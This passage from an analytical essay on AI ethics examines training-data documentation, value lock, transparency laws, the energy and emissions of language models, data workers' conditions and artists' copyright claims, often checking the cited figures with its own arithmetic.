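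This weakens one part of the argument in *Stochastic Parrots* but not another. Developers can change what a model does with skewed text, so the makeup of a crawl is a poor predictor of how a finished chatbot will treat people. Post-training, though, uses far less text than the first stage of training, and it can't easily supply knowledge of a dialect or community that was rare in the earlier text. A chatbot may be polite to a speaker of African American English and still misunderstand the question.

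Representation in the data also differs from what users want to hear. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. A model should probably understand many more dialects than it imitates. (Speakers of smaller languages have a more basic problem, since many have hardly any tools at all.)

### Value lock and the cost of retraining

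Bender and colleagues also worried that a model trained on old text may keep older norms in use after social movements have changed how people talk about each other. They called this value lock. Their example was Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's volunteers covered police shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and wrote and revised articles about earlier shootings. A model trained before that work would have learned an older account of the same events. Movements that the press ignored would leave little trace in the training data, whenever it was collected.

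The prediction rested on the assumption that even large companies could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. That assumption has proved wrong. Leading developers now release new models several times a year, and many chatbots can search the web before they answer, so they can find a term that activists adopted last month without being retrained.

Frequent releases do not automatically bring new norms, though. Some are existing models with further training, and even a model trained from scratch learns mostly from old text. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92% of C4's pages dated from 2011 to 2019, with some up to ten years older. If a developer adds a year of text to ten earlier years of equal size, the new text makes up only 9% of the total. Web search corrects outdated facts better than outdated attitudes, because nothing obvious would prompt a model to check whether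 its wording has become offensive. Search engines also tend to favour well-linked sites, as crawlers do.

Post-training can change those attitudes much faster than new web text can. Bender and colleagues anticipated this, suggesting that fine-tuning, a form of further training, might keep models up to date if developers chose the examples carefully and checked that the model's outlook had changed. Companies can now afford to do that, so whether a model keeps up with a social movement depends less on the cost of computing than on whether its developer has noticed the movement and agrees with it.

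Value lock remains more likely where nobody updates the model. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can run it unchanged for years, as the Home Office did with its face recognition software. Text from old models can also end up in the training data for new ones. Dodge and colleagues found machine-translated patents in a crawl from 2019 and expected the share of machine-written text to grow. A developer who trains on a recent crawl may therefore be collecting the phrasing of earlier chatbots, even from newly published pages.

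## Should datasets be documented before they are used?

Google trained language models on C4 before Dodge and colleagues worked out what text its list of banned words had removed. Gebru wanted dataset makers to document such details from the start, as manufacturers of electronic parts do.

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated as a draft in March 2018, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed that every dataset should come with a document like the datasheet that comes with every electronic component. A component's datasheet gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers read it before choosing a part because real capacitors, which all look alike on a circuit diagram, depart from the ideal in different ways, and a flaw that is harmless in one circuit can ruin another.

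A manufacturer can test a capacitor against international standards, but nobody has agreed on equivalent tests for a collection of web pages, so a datasheet for a dataset is mostly its makers' own account. This weakens the comparison between datasets and electronic components.

### A datasheet for an invented dataset

The questions fall into seven groups, which follow the stages of a dataset's life. Suppose a university laboratory has collected 50 million English web pages to train a small chatbot. The table gives one question from each group, slightly reworded, and the laboratory's honest answer.

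| Group | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the makers create the dataset? | To train a small English chatbot for research. |
| Composition | Which groups of people does it cover, and in what proportions? | Unknown. Most pages don't give the writer's age, gender or ethnicity. |
| Collection | Did the people concerned consent? | No. The laboratory skipped sites that refuse crawlers, but it has no way to reach most of the writers. |
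| Cleaning and labelling | Did the makers keep the raw data? | Yes, and the filtering code is public. Nobody has checked whose pages the filter removed. |
| Uses | For which tasks is the dataset unsuitable? | Medical advice and ranking job applicants. The laboratory can't foresee every other misuse. |
| Distribution | What licence covers it? | An open licence covers the code and the list of addresses. The websites' owners keep their rights to the text. |
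| Maintenance | Will the makers correct or delete entries? | Yes, until the grant ends in two years. They can't recall copies that others have downloaded. |

The laboratory can fully describe its own decisions, but it can't answer questions about the people who wrote the pages. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that with scraped data there is often no way to learn who the writers are or to ask for their consent. An answer of "unknown" is still useful, because a company planning a chatbot for pensioners would learn that nobody had checked whether the data included pensioners' writing.

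The team tested the questions with product groups at two large American technology companies. The groups tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with the law and asked for the relevant facts instead.

Gebru and her colleagues opposed automating dataset documentation. They wanted dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, so that an awkward answer could still change the plan. A program that fills in the form afterwards removes that chance. This is a good reason for people to answer the questions about purpose and consent, but a weaker reason for them to count languages or duplicate pages, which a program does better.

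Gebru and colleagues also said that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains or demonstrate its construct validity. A datasheet can still expose a lack of validity. If the makers of a dataset of "criminal" faces state that they used arrest photographs, a careful reader will see that the labels record arrests rather than crimes.

Model cards, which Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019, extend documentation from datasets to trained models. A card describes what a model is for and how well it performs, including for separate groups. In 2017, a card for Microsoft's gender classifier would have shown its high error rate for darker-skinned women next to its overall error rate.

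### Learning from archivists

Documentation is only one of the archival practices that Jo and Gebru wanted machine learning to adopt. They also ordered ways of collecting data by how much human supervision each involves. The "laissez-faire" end of the scale includes crawlers that collect whatever they find, as when developers gathered Flickr photographs for face recognition. Community archives are in the middle and are run by the people whose lives they record. The "interventionist" end includes curated collections such as the Hoover archives on the wars and revolutions of the 20th century, where specialists reject most of what doesn't fit. Jo and Gebru did not think one point on the scale was best for every project.

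They grouped their proposals under five headings.

- **Consent.** Mukurtu, a platform for indigenous communities, lets people upload their own material, describe it in their own words and decide who may see it. Contributors to training data could have similar choices.
- **Inclusivity.** An archive starts from a mission statement about what it wants to collect. The Schlesinger Library, for example, documents women's lives. Researchers in machine learning often start from whatever is easy to get, such as tweets and online news.
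- **Power.** Careful collection is expensive, which favours large institutions. Libraries share the cost through consortia, and smaller developers could do the same. Library consortia have also produced bureaucracy and new imbalances between rich and poor members, and technology companies have commercial reasons not to share.
- **Transparency.** Archivists record why they accepted or rejected material as well as what they hold, and several people review the decisions. Jo and Gebru called such layers of review "unheard of" in machine learning.
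- **Ethics and privacy.** An archivist who breaks the profession's code can lose membership of a professional body. Full-time data collectors with a similar body behind them could more easily resist an employer who wanted to cut corners.

Jo and Gebru's case study was WebText, the collection of pages linked from Reddit that OpenAI used for GPT-2. OpenAI kept pages whose links earned at least three more upvotes than downvotes, and excluded some sections of the site for sexual or offensive content. It did not explain which other sections it used or when it collected the links. Jo and Gebru drafted a mission statement that limited WebText to research. They also planned a companion collection of everyday American English from people who seldom write online, including older people, rural residents and immigrants. Staff would search community archives, record oral histories and send recording kits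 to places with little internet access.

The plan is specific enough to follow, but nobody carried it out for the paper, so the case study can't show that the resulting model would have been better. The obvious obstacle is labor, since WebText has 8 million documents and a person who spent one minute on each, working 2,000 hours a year, would need 67 years to look at them all. Jo and Gebru admitted they did not know how well archival methods would work at this scale. They also conceded that selective collection gives curators power over whose material counts, although they expected a committee to abuse it less than a single engineer would.

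### Collecting only what one can document

Bender and colleagues turned this advice into a limit on dataset size. They warned of documentation debt, in which a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They recommended budgeting for documentation at the outset and collecting only as much data "as can be thoroughly documented within that budget".

They did not define "thoroughly", and the rule's effect depends almost entirely on that word. The smallest training set in their survey of recent models was BERT's, at 16 gigabytes. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 90 working years to read it, assuming six bytes a word. GPT-3's 570 gigabytes would take about 3,200 working years. If thorough documentation means that somebody has read everything, the rule would have forbidden nearly every model they discussed.

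A looser standard would accept a description of the sources and filters, along with automatic counts of what the data contain. The 745-gigabyte C4 dataset could have met this standard, since Dodge and colleagues produced much of this information after its release. Under this standard, the rule would have allowed very large datasets only if their developers disclosed this information.

The strict version would also have ruled out most of the popular AI products, because they rely on training data that no team could read. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users in three years. A rich company could hire more documentation staff and collect more data, but a university could not, so the rule would also worsen the imbalance that Jo and Gebru hoped to correct.

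### The abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known example in favour of the rule is LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned web images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse material. The researchers avoided viewing the pictures and relied mainly on software that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. They identified more than 3,000 suspected cases, and outside specialists confirmed about 1,000. LAION took the dataset offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

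LAION had published a dataset it had not adequately checked. One of the dataset makers interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) made the general point that collections of this size are hard to oversee.

But an ordinary datasheet would probably not have revealed the images. Three thousand cases in nearly six billion is about one in two million. A checker would need a random sample of about six million images to have a 95% chance of finding at least one (roughly 3/*p* for an item that occurs at rate *p*). A fingerprint search can cover the entire collection, so the case supports compulsory screening before release more directly than a limit on size.

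A dataset's size still matters for material that fingerprints miss, because fingerprints match only pictures that investigators have already catalogued. Finding new ones takes other software or human reviewers, who can't inspect billions of images. Openness also mattered, because outsiders could examine LAION-5B through the links LAION had published but could not have examined a company's private collection.

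### Do newer tools make the rule unnecessary?

Large datasets have become easier to examine after collection since 2025. That year the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which searches trillions of words of training text within seconds for passages that match an answer from one of the institute's chatbots. The same year, a group led by the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is openly licensed or in the public domain. It is more than ten times the size of C4, and its makers recorded where the text came from and why they believed they could use it. Models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of similar size, though well below the best systems of 2025.

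These projects weaken the claim that a dataset can be too large to document afterwards, and they make it harder for developers to say that documentation is impossible. But a search tool helps only someone who knows what to look for. It can show that a racist forum is in the data, but readers can learn little from a list of what is present about which communities are missing. Neither project can establish that every writer welcomed the use of their text.

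Few developers take the opportunity to document their datasets. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable "open" releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source asks for. A public consortium in Switzerland, however, published its national model with the data and training code.

### Who fills in the forms

Datasheets spread quickly at first. By January 2020 Microsoft, Google and IBM were testing them internally, according to Gebru and colleagues, and some academics were publishing them with new datasets.

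Later studies found that many forms were incomplete. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, encourages them to document each upload with a card. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data had the least text. A companion study of about 32,000 model cards found that developers usually described the training. Limitations and evaluation results are much of the reason for having a card, but developers often left them out.

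Zhao and colleagues help to explain the gaps. They interviewed 30 people who had each made at least one dataset with fairness in mind, and who ought to know the guidance better than most. Their awareness of it was limited, and one person could not recall coming across any explicit guidelines. Many said that careful data work brought little money or professional credit. Some could not have completed a full datasheet because the firms that supplied their annotators kept the workers' pay or identities confidential.

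Large companies disclose even less about their data. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, from 2025, scored 13 developers on 100 items of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the drop may come from changes to the test, since only nine items stayed the same and the team made several others stricter. Also, only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14, and companies that do so tend to score higher. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

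Scores on training data were especially low. Companies earned 31% of the available points for explaining how they acquired their data and 15% for describing its size, languages, subject matter and accessibility. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for the description. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to disclose little, but IBM earned every point in both categories, so a commercial developer can disclose this information. However, IBM mostly sells to businesses and may lose less by disclosing it than a company competing to build the most capable model.

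Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. This gives some support to Gebru's 2026 complaint that researchers neglect to keep training and test data separate. Outsiders can't rule out that test questions leaked into training, though the finding doesn't prove that they did.

### What the law now requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released earlier. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026.

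Providers must use the Commission's template to report the types and approximate amounts of data, the main public datasets, and the websites that supplied the most crawled content, generally the top 10% of domains. They must also say whether they used customers' data or machine-generated data, and describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal material. The template does not require them to list individual works.

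California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 12 topics that a developer must address in a public summary of its training data. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the data were collected, any cleaning, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material. The law sets no penalty of its own, but the state could probably enforce it through California's unfair competition law.

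Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged AB 2013, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. California replies that the law requires only factual, high-level descriptions that help people compare products. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, and an appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remained in force.

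Early disclosures under these laws have been vague. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, cites OpenAI's Californian summary, which names broad categories such as public internet sources, licensed datasets and user data. A copyright holder can't tell from it whether OpenAI used a particular book. Orr doubts that more detail would be enough, because a list of contents doesn't show why a developer chose them or how its crawler selected pages. Jo and Gebru's proposal to keep records of each decision addresses this criticism better than either law does. AB 2013 also leaves out several of the datasheet's questions, including whether people consented, what the data workers earned and which uses would be unsuitable.

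Its 12 topics otherwise resemble the datasheet's questions on composition, collection and cleaning. An influence is plausible, but the resemblance is the only evidence for it. The European connection is better documented, though indirect. Wan and colleagues list the datasheets paper among about 20 works behind the transparency index's original indicators. They also report that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models incorporated the index's 2023 edition, though this is the index team's own account. In a separate annex on high-risk systems, the Act also calls for "datasheets" describing the training data. It cites no research, and engineers had used the term for decades, but Gebru and her colleagues had proposed applying it to datasets in 2018.

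## Who pays for large models, and who benefits?

Even a fully documented model can distribute its harms and benefits unfairly. In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and colleagues argued that the environmental damage from ever larger language models falls hardest on the people least likely to benefit from them. Gebru and different co-authors later made related complaints on behalf of data workers and artists.

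### The argument from the Maldives and Sudan

Bender and colleagues' main example concerned two countries exposed to climate change. The Maldives are likely to be under water by 2100, and floods in Sudan had recently affected 800,000 people. They asked whether it was fair for people in these countries to bear the environmental harm of large English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, or for Sudanese Arabic.

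1. Training and running large models adds to climate change.
2. Climate change reaches the world's most marginalised people first.
3. Those people gain little from large models.
4. It is unjust to impose a cost on people who gain little in return and have no say.

The first three claims are factual and the last is moral. Bender and colleagues posed the moral claim as a question and only implied the part about having a say. They concluded that researchers should prioritize energy efficiency and cost, which is a much weaker demand than a ban.

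The claim about who suffers first from climate change is the least controversial. The claim about who gains was broadly true of language technology in 2021. Bender and colleagues cited a finding that over 90% of the world's languages, used by more than a billion people, had little or no support from language technology. Even in rich countries, they added, a voice assistant mostly serves people who can afford one and who speak in a way it can process. Developers could spread the benefits more widely by building good models for Dhivehi and other neglected languages, but training them would add to the emissions.

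The moral premise is too broad. A flood victim in Sudan gains nothing from a tourist's flight between New York and San Francisco either, yet few people would call every such flight an injustice. A critic who singles out language models has to show that their emissions bring very little benefit or are easy to avoid. Bender and colleagues offered some evidence that the benefit is small, citing a case in which researchers spent about $150,000 on computing to raise a standard translation score by 0.1 points. Their demand for efficiency also fits the idea that avoidable waste is hard to defend, even when the product is useful.

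The winners' gains help a flooded family only if somebody actually compensates it. This is true even if, as an economist might reply, the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

### What the 284 tonnes measured

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the electricity needed to train several language systems. To show how much carbon dioxide training can emit, Bender and colleagues cited the paper's estimate of 284 tonnes, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person.

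Bender and colleagues described the 284 tonnes as the result of training a model with "neural architecture search", in which a program tries out many candidate designs to find a better one. Strubell and colleagues calculated the search's emissions from a Google paper that reported 979 million training steps, rather than running the search themselves.

They assumed that each step took as long as a step in training the large version of the Transformer, a standard design for language models, on eight graphics processors. On that assumption, the search would have taken 274,120 hours. At 1,515 watts, plus 58% for cooling and other overheads, it would have used about 656,000 kilowatt-hours. American power generation emitted an average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so the search would have emitted 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes. By the same method, training the large Transformer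 once emitted 192 pounds, so quoting 284 tonnes as the emissions from training that one model overstates them by a factor of more than 3,000.

In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) used Google's own records to put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the earlier estimate. That estimate did not reflect that the search compared designs on small stand-in tasks and gave only the best ones full-size training. This misunderstanding alone made the estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. Google's more efficient chips and data centres account for the remaining factor of almost five.

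Seven of the nine researchers in Patterson's group worked at Google, which had objected to the environmental section of *Stochastic Parrots*. They had an interest in a low emissions estimate, but they also had information that outsiders lacked. Strubell and colleagues could hardly have known about the stand-in tasks, which Patterson and colleagues admitted were not obvious from the original paper.

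| Computation | Electricity (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| One training run of the large Transformer, as estimated by Strubell and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Google's search for a better design, as estimated by Strubell and colleagues | 656 | 284 |
| The same search, according to Patterson and colleagues | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Training GShard, a Google translation model | 24 | 4.3 |
| Training GPT-3 | 1,287 | 552 |

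The correction invalidates the example, but much of the argument still holds. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, one of the models that *Stochastic Parrots* was about, emitted nearly twice the discredited figure, or about as much as three round trips by a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York.

Their results count against the claim in *Stochastic Parrots* that environmental impact grows with a model's size. GShard has three and a half times as many parameters as GPT-3, but training it emitted less than 1% as much carbon. GShard uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each word. The choice of data centre also affects emissions, since the carbon emitted per unit of electricity can vary five- to tenfold within one country.

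### How much energy does an answer use?

A developer trains a model once, but people may then use it billions of times. Patterson and colleagues express the whole footprint as:

(training energy + number of queries × energy per query) × carbon emitted per unit of energy

Bender and colleagues also recognised that running a model might eventually cost more than training it, and suggested that developers choose models that are cheap to run.

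The best-documented figure for a chatbot's electricity use per prompt comes from Google, which has an interest in the result. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at the company (2025) reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. Training GPT-3 used as much electricity as about 5.4 billion such prompts.

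The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of the total, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, machines on standby 0.02, and cooling and other overheads 0.02. Counting only the chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10, so estimates can easily differ by a factor of two or more depending on what they include. Elsworth and colleagues left out training and users' own devices.

Their carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt is more favorable to Google than the energy figure because it accounts for the clean power the company buys. Counting those purchases lowered Google's average emissions in 2024 from 345 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. If they were left out, the part of the carbon figure due to electricity would be nearly four times as high.

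Other estimates for short chats are similar. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain how the company had measured it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates about 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's answer to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

Agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software, use far more energy. The database *TokWatt* (2026) gives about 150 watt-hours for one delegated task, with a range of 60 to 290. This estimate is roughly 600 times Google's figure for a text prompt, but it relies on the usage logs of two people. Much of the uncertainty is about how much energy a model uses to reread text it has already processed, which no provider discloses. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* describes one heavy user who sent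 1,138 prompts in eight weeks. At the published rates for chat, those prompts would have used about 0.3 kilowatt-hours, but estimates for the agents' actual work ranged from 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours.

### How the total can rise while each use gets cheaper

Google's median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, mostly because of better models. Yet data centres keep using more electricity. According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, they consumed 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will need about 950 by 2030. These figures cover every kind of data centre, including those that handle email and video. The 2025 total was about 1.7% of the world's electricity, based on the global figure of 28,600 terawatt-hours in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).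 According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data-centre demand grew by 17% that year, compared with 3% for electricity as a whole. Demand from centres built for AI grew by 50%.

Total energy is the number of uses multiplied by the energy per use. If each use needs half as much energy, the total still rises when people use the system more than twice as often. This is the rebound effect, also known as the Jevons paradox after an 1865 observation that more efficient coal engines had increased coal use.

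Whether greater energy efficiency raises or lowers total energy use depends on how strongly demand responds to cost. Suppose the cost per use falls in proportion to the energy per use, and a 1% fall in cost increases the number of uses by about *e*%. Multiplying the energy per use by *r* then multiplies total energy use by *r*^(1 − *e*). Halving the energy per use cuts the total by 29% when *e* is 0.5, leaves it unchanged when *e* is 1, and raises it by 41% when *e* is 1.5.

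Electricity use can also rise without any increase in the number of requests if people start asking for different things. Suppose that 99 of every 100 requests are chats that use 0.24 watt-hours each, and one is an agent task that uses 150 watt-hours. The average is 1.74 watt-hours, seven times as high as for chats alone, and the agent task uses 86% of the electricity. *TokWatt* calculates that if a billion people each delegated ten tasks and asked for twenty short answers a day, their requests would draw about 63 gigawatts, close to the average power of all the world's data centres in 2026.

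*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that developers would put even a thousandfold gain in software efficiency toward deeper reasoning and wider use. *Expert Assessment* (2025) treats higher total consumption as the normal result of efficiency gains in this industry. History does not fully support this view. Patterson and colleagues cite a study in which data centres increased their computing capacity by 550% after 2010 but their energy use by only 6%. The growth in energy use since then also has causes other than cheap computing, such as more capable models and enormous investment.

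The argument about the Maldives depends more on total emissions than on the energy used per prompt. The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, about 2% of the global electricity sector's emissions. By this estimate, large models add to climate change but are a small part of it. Small contributions can still be unfair, since a great many of them together cause climate change, but the same objection then applies to most other uses of electricity.

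Bender and colleagues also warned that data centres take green energy away from other uses. Patterson and colleagues replied that when a company buys renewable power, the money pays for new wind turbines and solar panels. Some evidence supports each view. Technology companies accounted for around 40% of corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, but American data-centre developers facing long waits for grid connections are planning their own gas plants. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

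### Towns that got a say

On 3 November 2026, some potential neighbours of American data centres could vote on them, which people in the Maldives cannot do. Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures and favoured limits on data centres in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed development. In the remaining vote, Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

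Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reported that voters' main concerns about data centers were electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traced the opposition to an older struggle against environmental racism. Black-led groups in Memphis had already challenged the pollution from an xAI facility and the lack of public oversight. Mahoney wrote that they demanded a meaningful say in whether such facilities get built at all, which is close to the moral premise in *Stochastic Parrots*.

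The results are somewhat weaker than the headlines suggest. Mahoney wrote that voters outside Harwood had banned construction or halted all planned facilities, but nine of the 41 measures in Bonatesta's count were non-binding, and others only changed zoning or required financial guarantees. About half of the 41 were in Ohio. Towns that hold such votes are also likely to have strong opposition already, so the share of voters who rejected data centres, 77%, is a poor guide to national opinion.

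Fears that data centres will raise electricity bills are plausible, but the effect depends on the place. The IEA found that a large new customer can raise prices where power is scarce, because new plants and lines cost money, and can lower them where there is spare capacity. Regulators can charge data centres for the grid upgrades they need. A local ban protects the residents who voted for it, but the developer may build in another town, perhaps one with less political influence.

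### The people who label and moderate

Unlike people in Sudan, who never agreed to bear the costs of language models, data workers accepted their jobs. In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 essay in Noema magazine, Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru argue that companies exploit people who have few alternatives. The essay draws on press reports, other people's research and the three writers' own experience, and is not a survey. Williams had been an Amazon delivery driver, and Miceli had studied data workers in Syria, Bulgaria and Argentina.

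Gebru and her colleagues trace the modern system of data labelling to ImageNet, a 2009 collection of labelled photographs. Its makers used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that splits large jobs among many workers, in tasks paying as little as a few cents. Even a university can afford to have a million pictures labelled this way. Companies now send such work to countries including Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela, usually through contractors. The instructions are often in English, which many of the workers don't speak, and workers who misunderstand the rules can lose access to the platform.

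Williams and colleagues reported that data workers earned as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. They also cited an average of $1.77 per task, but what that amounts to per hour depends on how long a task takes. Someone who finishes a task every ten minutes earns $10.62 an hour, while someone who needs an hour, including unpaid time spent looking for work, earns $1.77. The $1.46 figure is more informative because it is hourly, but it is the bottom of the range and doesn't show what most data workers earn.

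Content moderators remove violent and abusive material, and their decisions also serve as training data. At Sama, a contractor for Meta in Kenya, software monitored whether moderators judged each violent video within 50 seconds, regardless of its length. Some feared they would lose their jobs after a few violations. Williams and colleagues reported anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress among moderators, who received little or no psychological support.

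The Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project that Miceli leads, has data workers investigate and describe their own workplaces. In *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*, Ankers Brailsford cites a 2024 report from the project in which Fasica Gebrekidan connects content moderation with mental illness and drug dependency among African workers. Such testimony can reveal conditions that an outside researcher would not think to ask about, but not how common they are, because the people who come forward are not a random sample. A random sample would be hard to get while workers fear dismissal and contractors keep their identities confidential.

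The link to AI is less direct in other parts of the essay. Williams and colleagues included Amazon's drivers, who suffered 18.3 injuries per 100 drivers in 2021, and described how some buckled their seat belts behind their backs to save time without alerting the monitoring software. These serious harms come from automated management rather than from training large models, though Williams and colleagues argued that data about the drivers might one day be used to train their replacements. Amazon said the cameras in its vans were meant to reduce distracted driving and speeding, and denied earlier suspicions that it was misusing workers' data.

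Poorly paid people in developing countries still do much of the hidden work behind AI products, according to an Agence France-Presse report that Wilkins relayed in Futurism.

A defender of the industry could say that these jobs must be better than the alternatives, or workers would not take them. Williams and colleagues partly accepted this, writing that more employers should hire refugees and other vulnerable people, but with proper protection. The standard of comparison remains in dispute. A job can pay more than the local alternatives and still pay workers a tiny share of the value they create, and an employer can raise someone's income while damaging their health.

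Williams and colleagues also expected that treating workers better would slow the spread of harmful systems by changing companies' calculations. Rough arithmetic makes this doubtful. If a million full-time data workers earned $1.46 an hour, raising their pay to $10 would cost about $17 billion a year, around 4% of the more than $400 billion that five large technology companies invested in 2025. Companies could afford that without building much less, which also makes the low wages harder to excuse.

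Strikes and unions could have a greater effect than wages alone, and Williams and colleagues put most of their hope in alliances between well-paid and badly paid staff. Their main example is Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two Amazon designers who had organised climate protests. Amazon fired them shortly after their group invited office staff to hear from warehouse workers. The US labour board found the firings illegal, and the company later settled with both women. The timing suggests the alliance worried Amazon more than the climate campaign had, although one case can't show how companies generally react.

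### Artists and authors

Artists whose pictures helped train image generators received no wage. In *AI Art and Its Impact on Artists*, Jiang, Gebru and colleagues described the resulting harms, including lost income, damaged reputations, plagiarism and copyright infringement. They accepted that image generators could be useful. They recommended laws that force companies to disclose their training data, and tools that help artists keep their work out of it.

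These harms need different kinds of evidence. A near-copy of a painting is evidence of plagiarism by itself, but the number of generated pictures is a poor measure of lost income. An illustrator loses income when a publisher generates a book cover instead of commissioning one, but not when someone generates a picture as a joke for a friend. To measure the loss, a researcher would have to compare the change in illustrators' earnings after image generators appeared with the change for similar workers unaffected by the generators.

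The damage may also depend on whether buyers can tell human work from generated work. Makridis, in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, expects the distribution of gains to depend largely on rules and rights. He argues that if audiences value work made by people, reliable proof of a picture's origin will be worth money. Artists could then charge more for human work, but those who produce cheap stock images would probably benefit least.

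American courts have so far given creators only partial support. The Rio Times summarised the main rulings in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). In June 2025 two judges in California ruled that AI companies had made fair use of books, which does not require permission, but one of the judges said that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its decision leaves open whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

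Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. It concerned how the company got the books and did not establish that training requires a licence. It also does nothing for illustrators. Even if illustrators clearly won a case over copying, they might not recover their income, because copyright protects particular works but generally not a style. A company could license a large picture library, legally train a generator on it, and still take commissions away from artists whose work was never in the library.

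### Who gets the gains

More than a billion people now use AI, so its benefits have spread much further than *Stochastic Parrots* suggested they would. Most of these users probably pay nothing, since more than 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, according to Epoch AI. Free chatbots can reach people who could never have bought a smart speaker.

Counting users doesn't measure how much each one benefits. A blind person who asks a chatbot to read out a letter may gain far more than a sighted person who asks for a recipe, and a student without a tutor may gain more than one with a good teacher. People with access may also benefit little if the chatbot works badly in their language or dialect. To find out whether poorer and disabled people benefit, researchers need to compare how they do at school, at work or in daily life with and without the tools.

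Forecasts of economic growth are closer to what Bender and colleagues feared. The IEA expects AI to add most to growth in high-income countries, particularly the United States, and in knowledge-based services, with smaller gains in poorer economies. If so, people in Sudan will benefit from AI, but much less than people in California.

AI might also reduce some of the damage. The IEA estimates that established applications, such as software that makes factories more efficient, could save 3% of the world's final energy use by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. It also estimates that faster growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% that year, which might cancel the saving. Many of those applications don't need a large language model, and Gebru would prefer smaller systems built for one task.

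The revenue from large models goes to far fewer people than the benefits of using them. Major model providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times as much revenue, so each user now brings in about two-thirds more on average. The companies are passing much of this money on to suppliers of chips, turbines and electrical equipment, so it isn't all profit. But five companies now invest more each year than the whole world spends on oil and gas production, and they decide what to build with that money. They could use those budgets to pay data workers more, license pictures and cover the cost of new power lines, but the Maldives would still have no way to charge them for climate damage.

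## Does the ethical case depend on whether language models understand?

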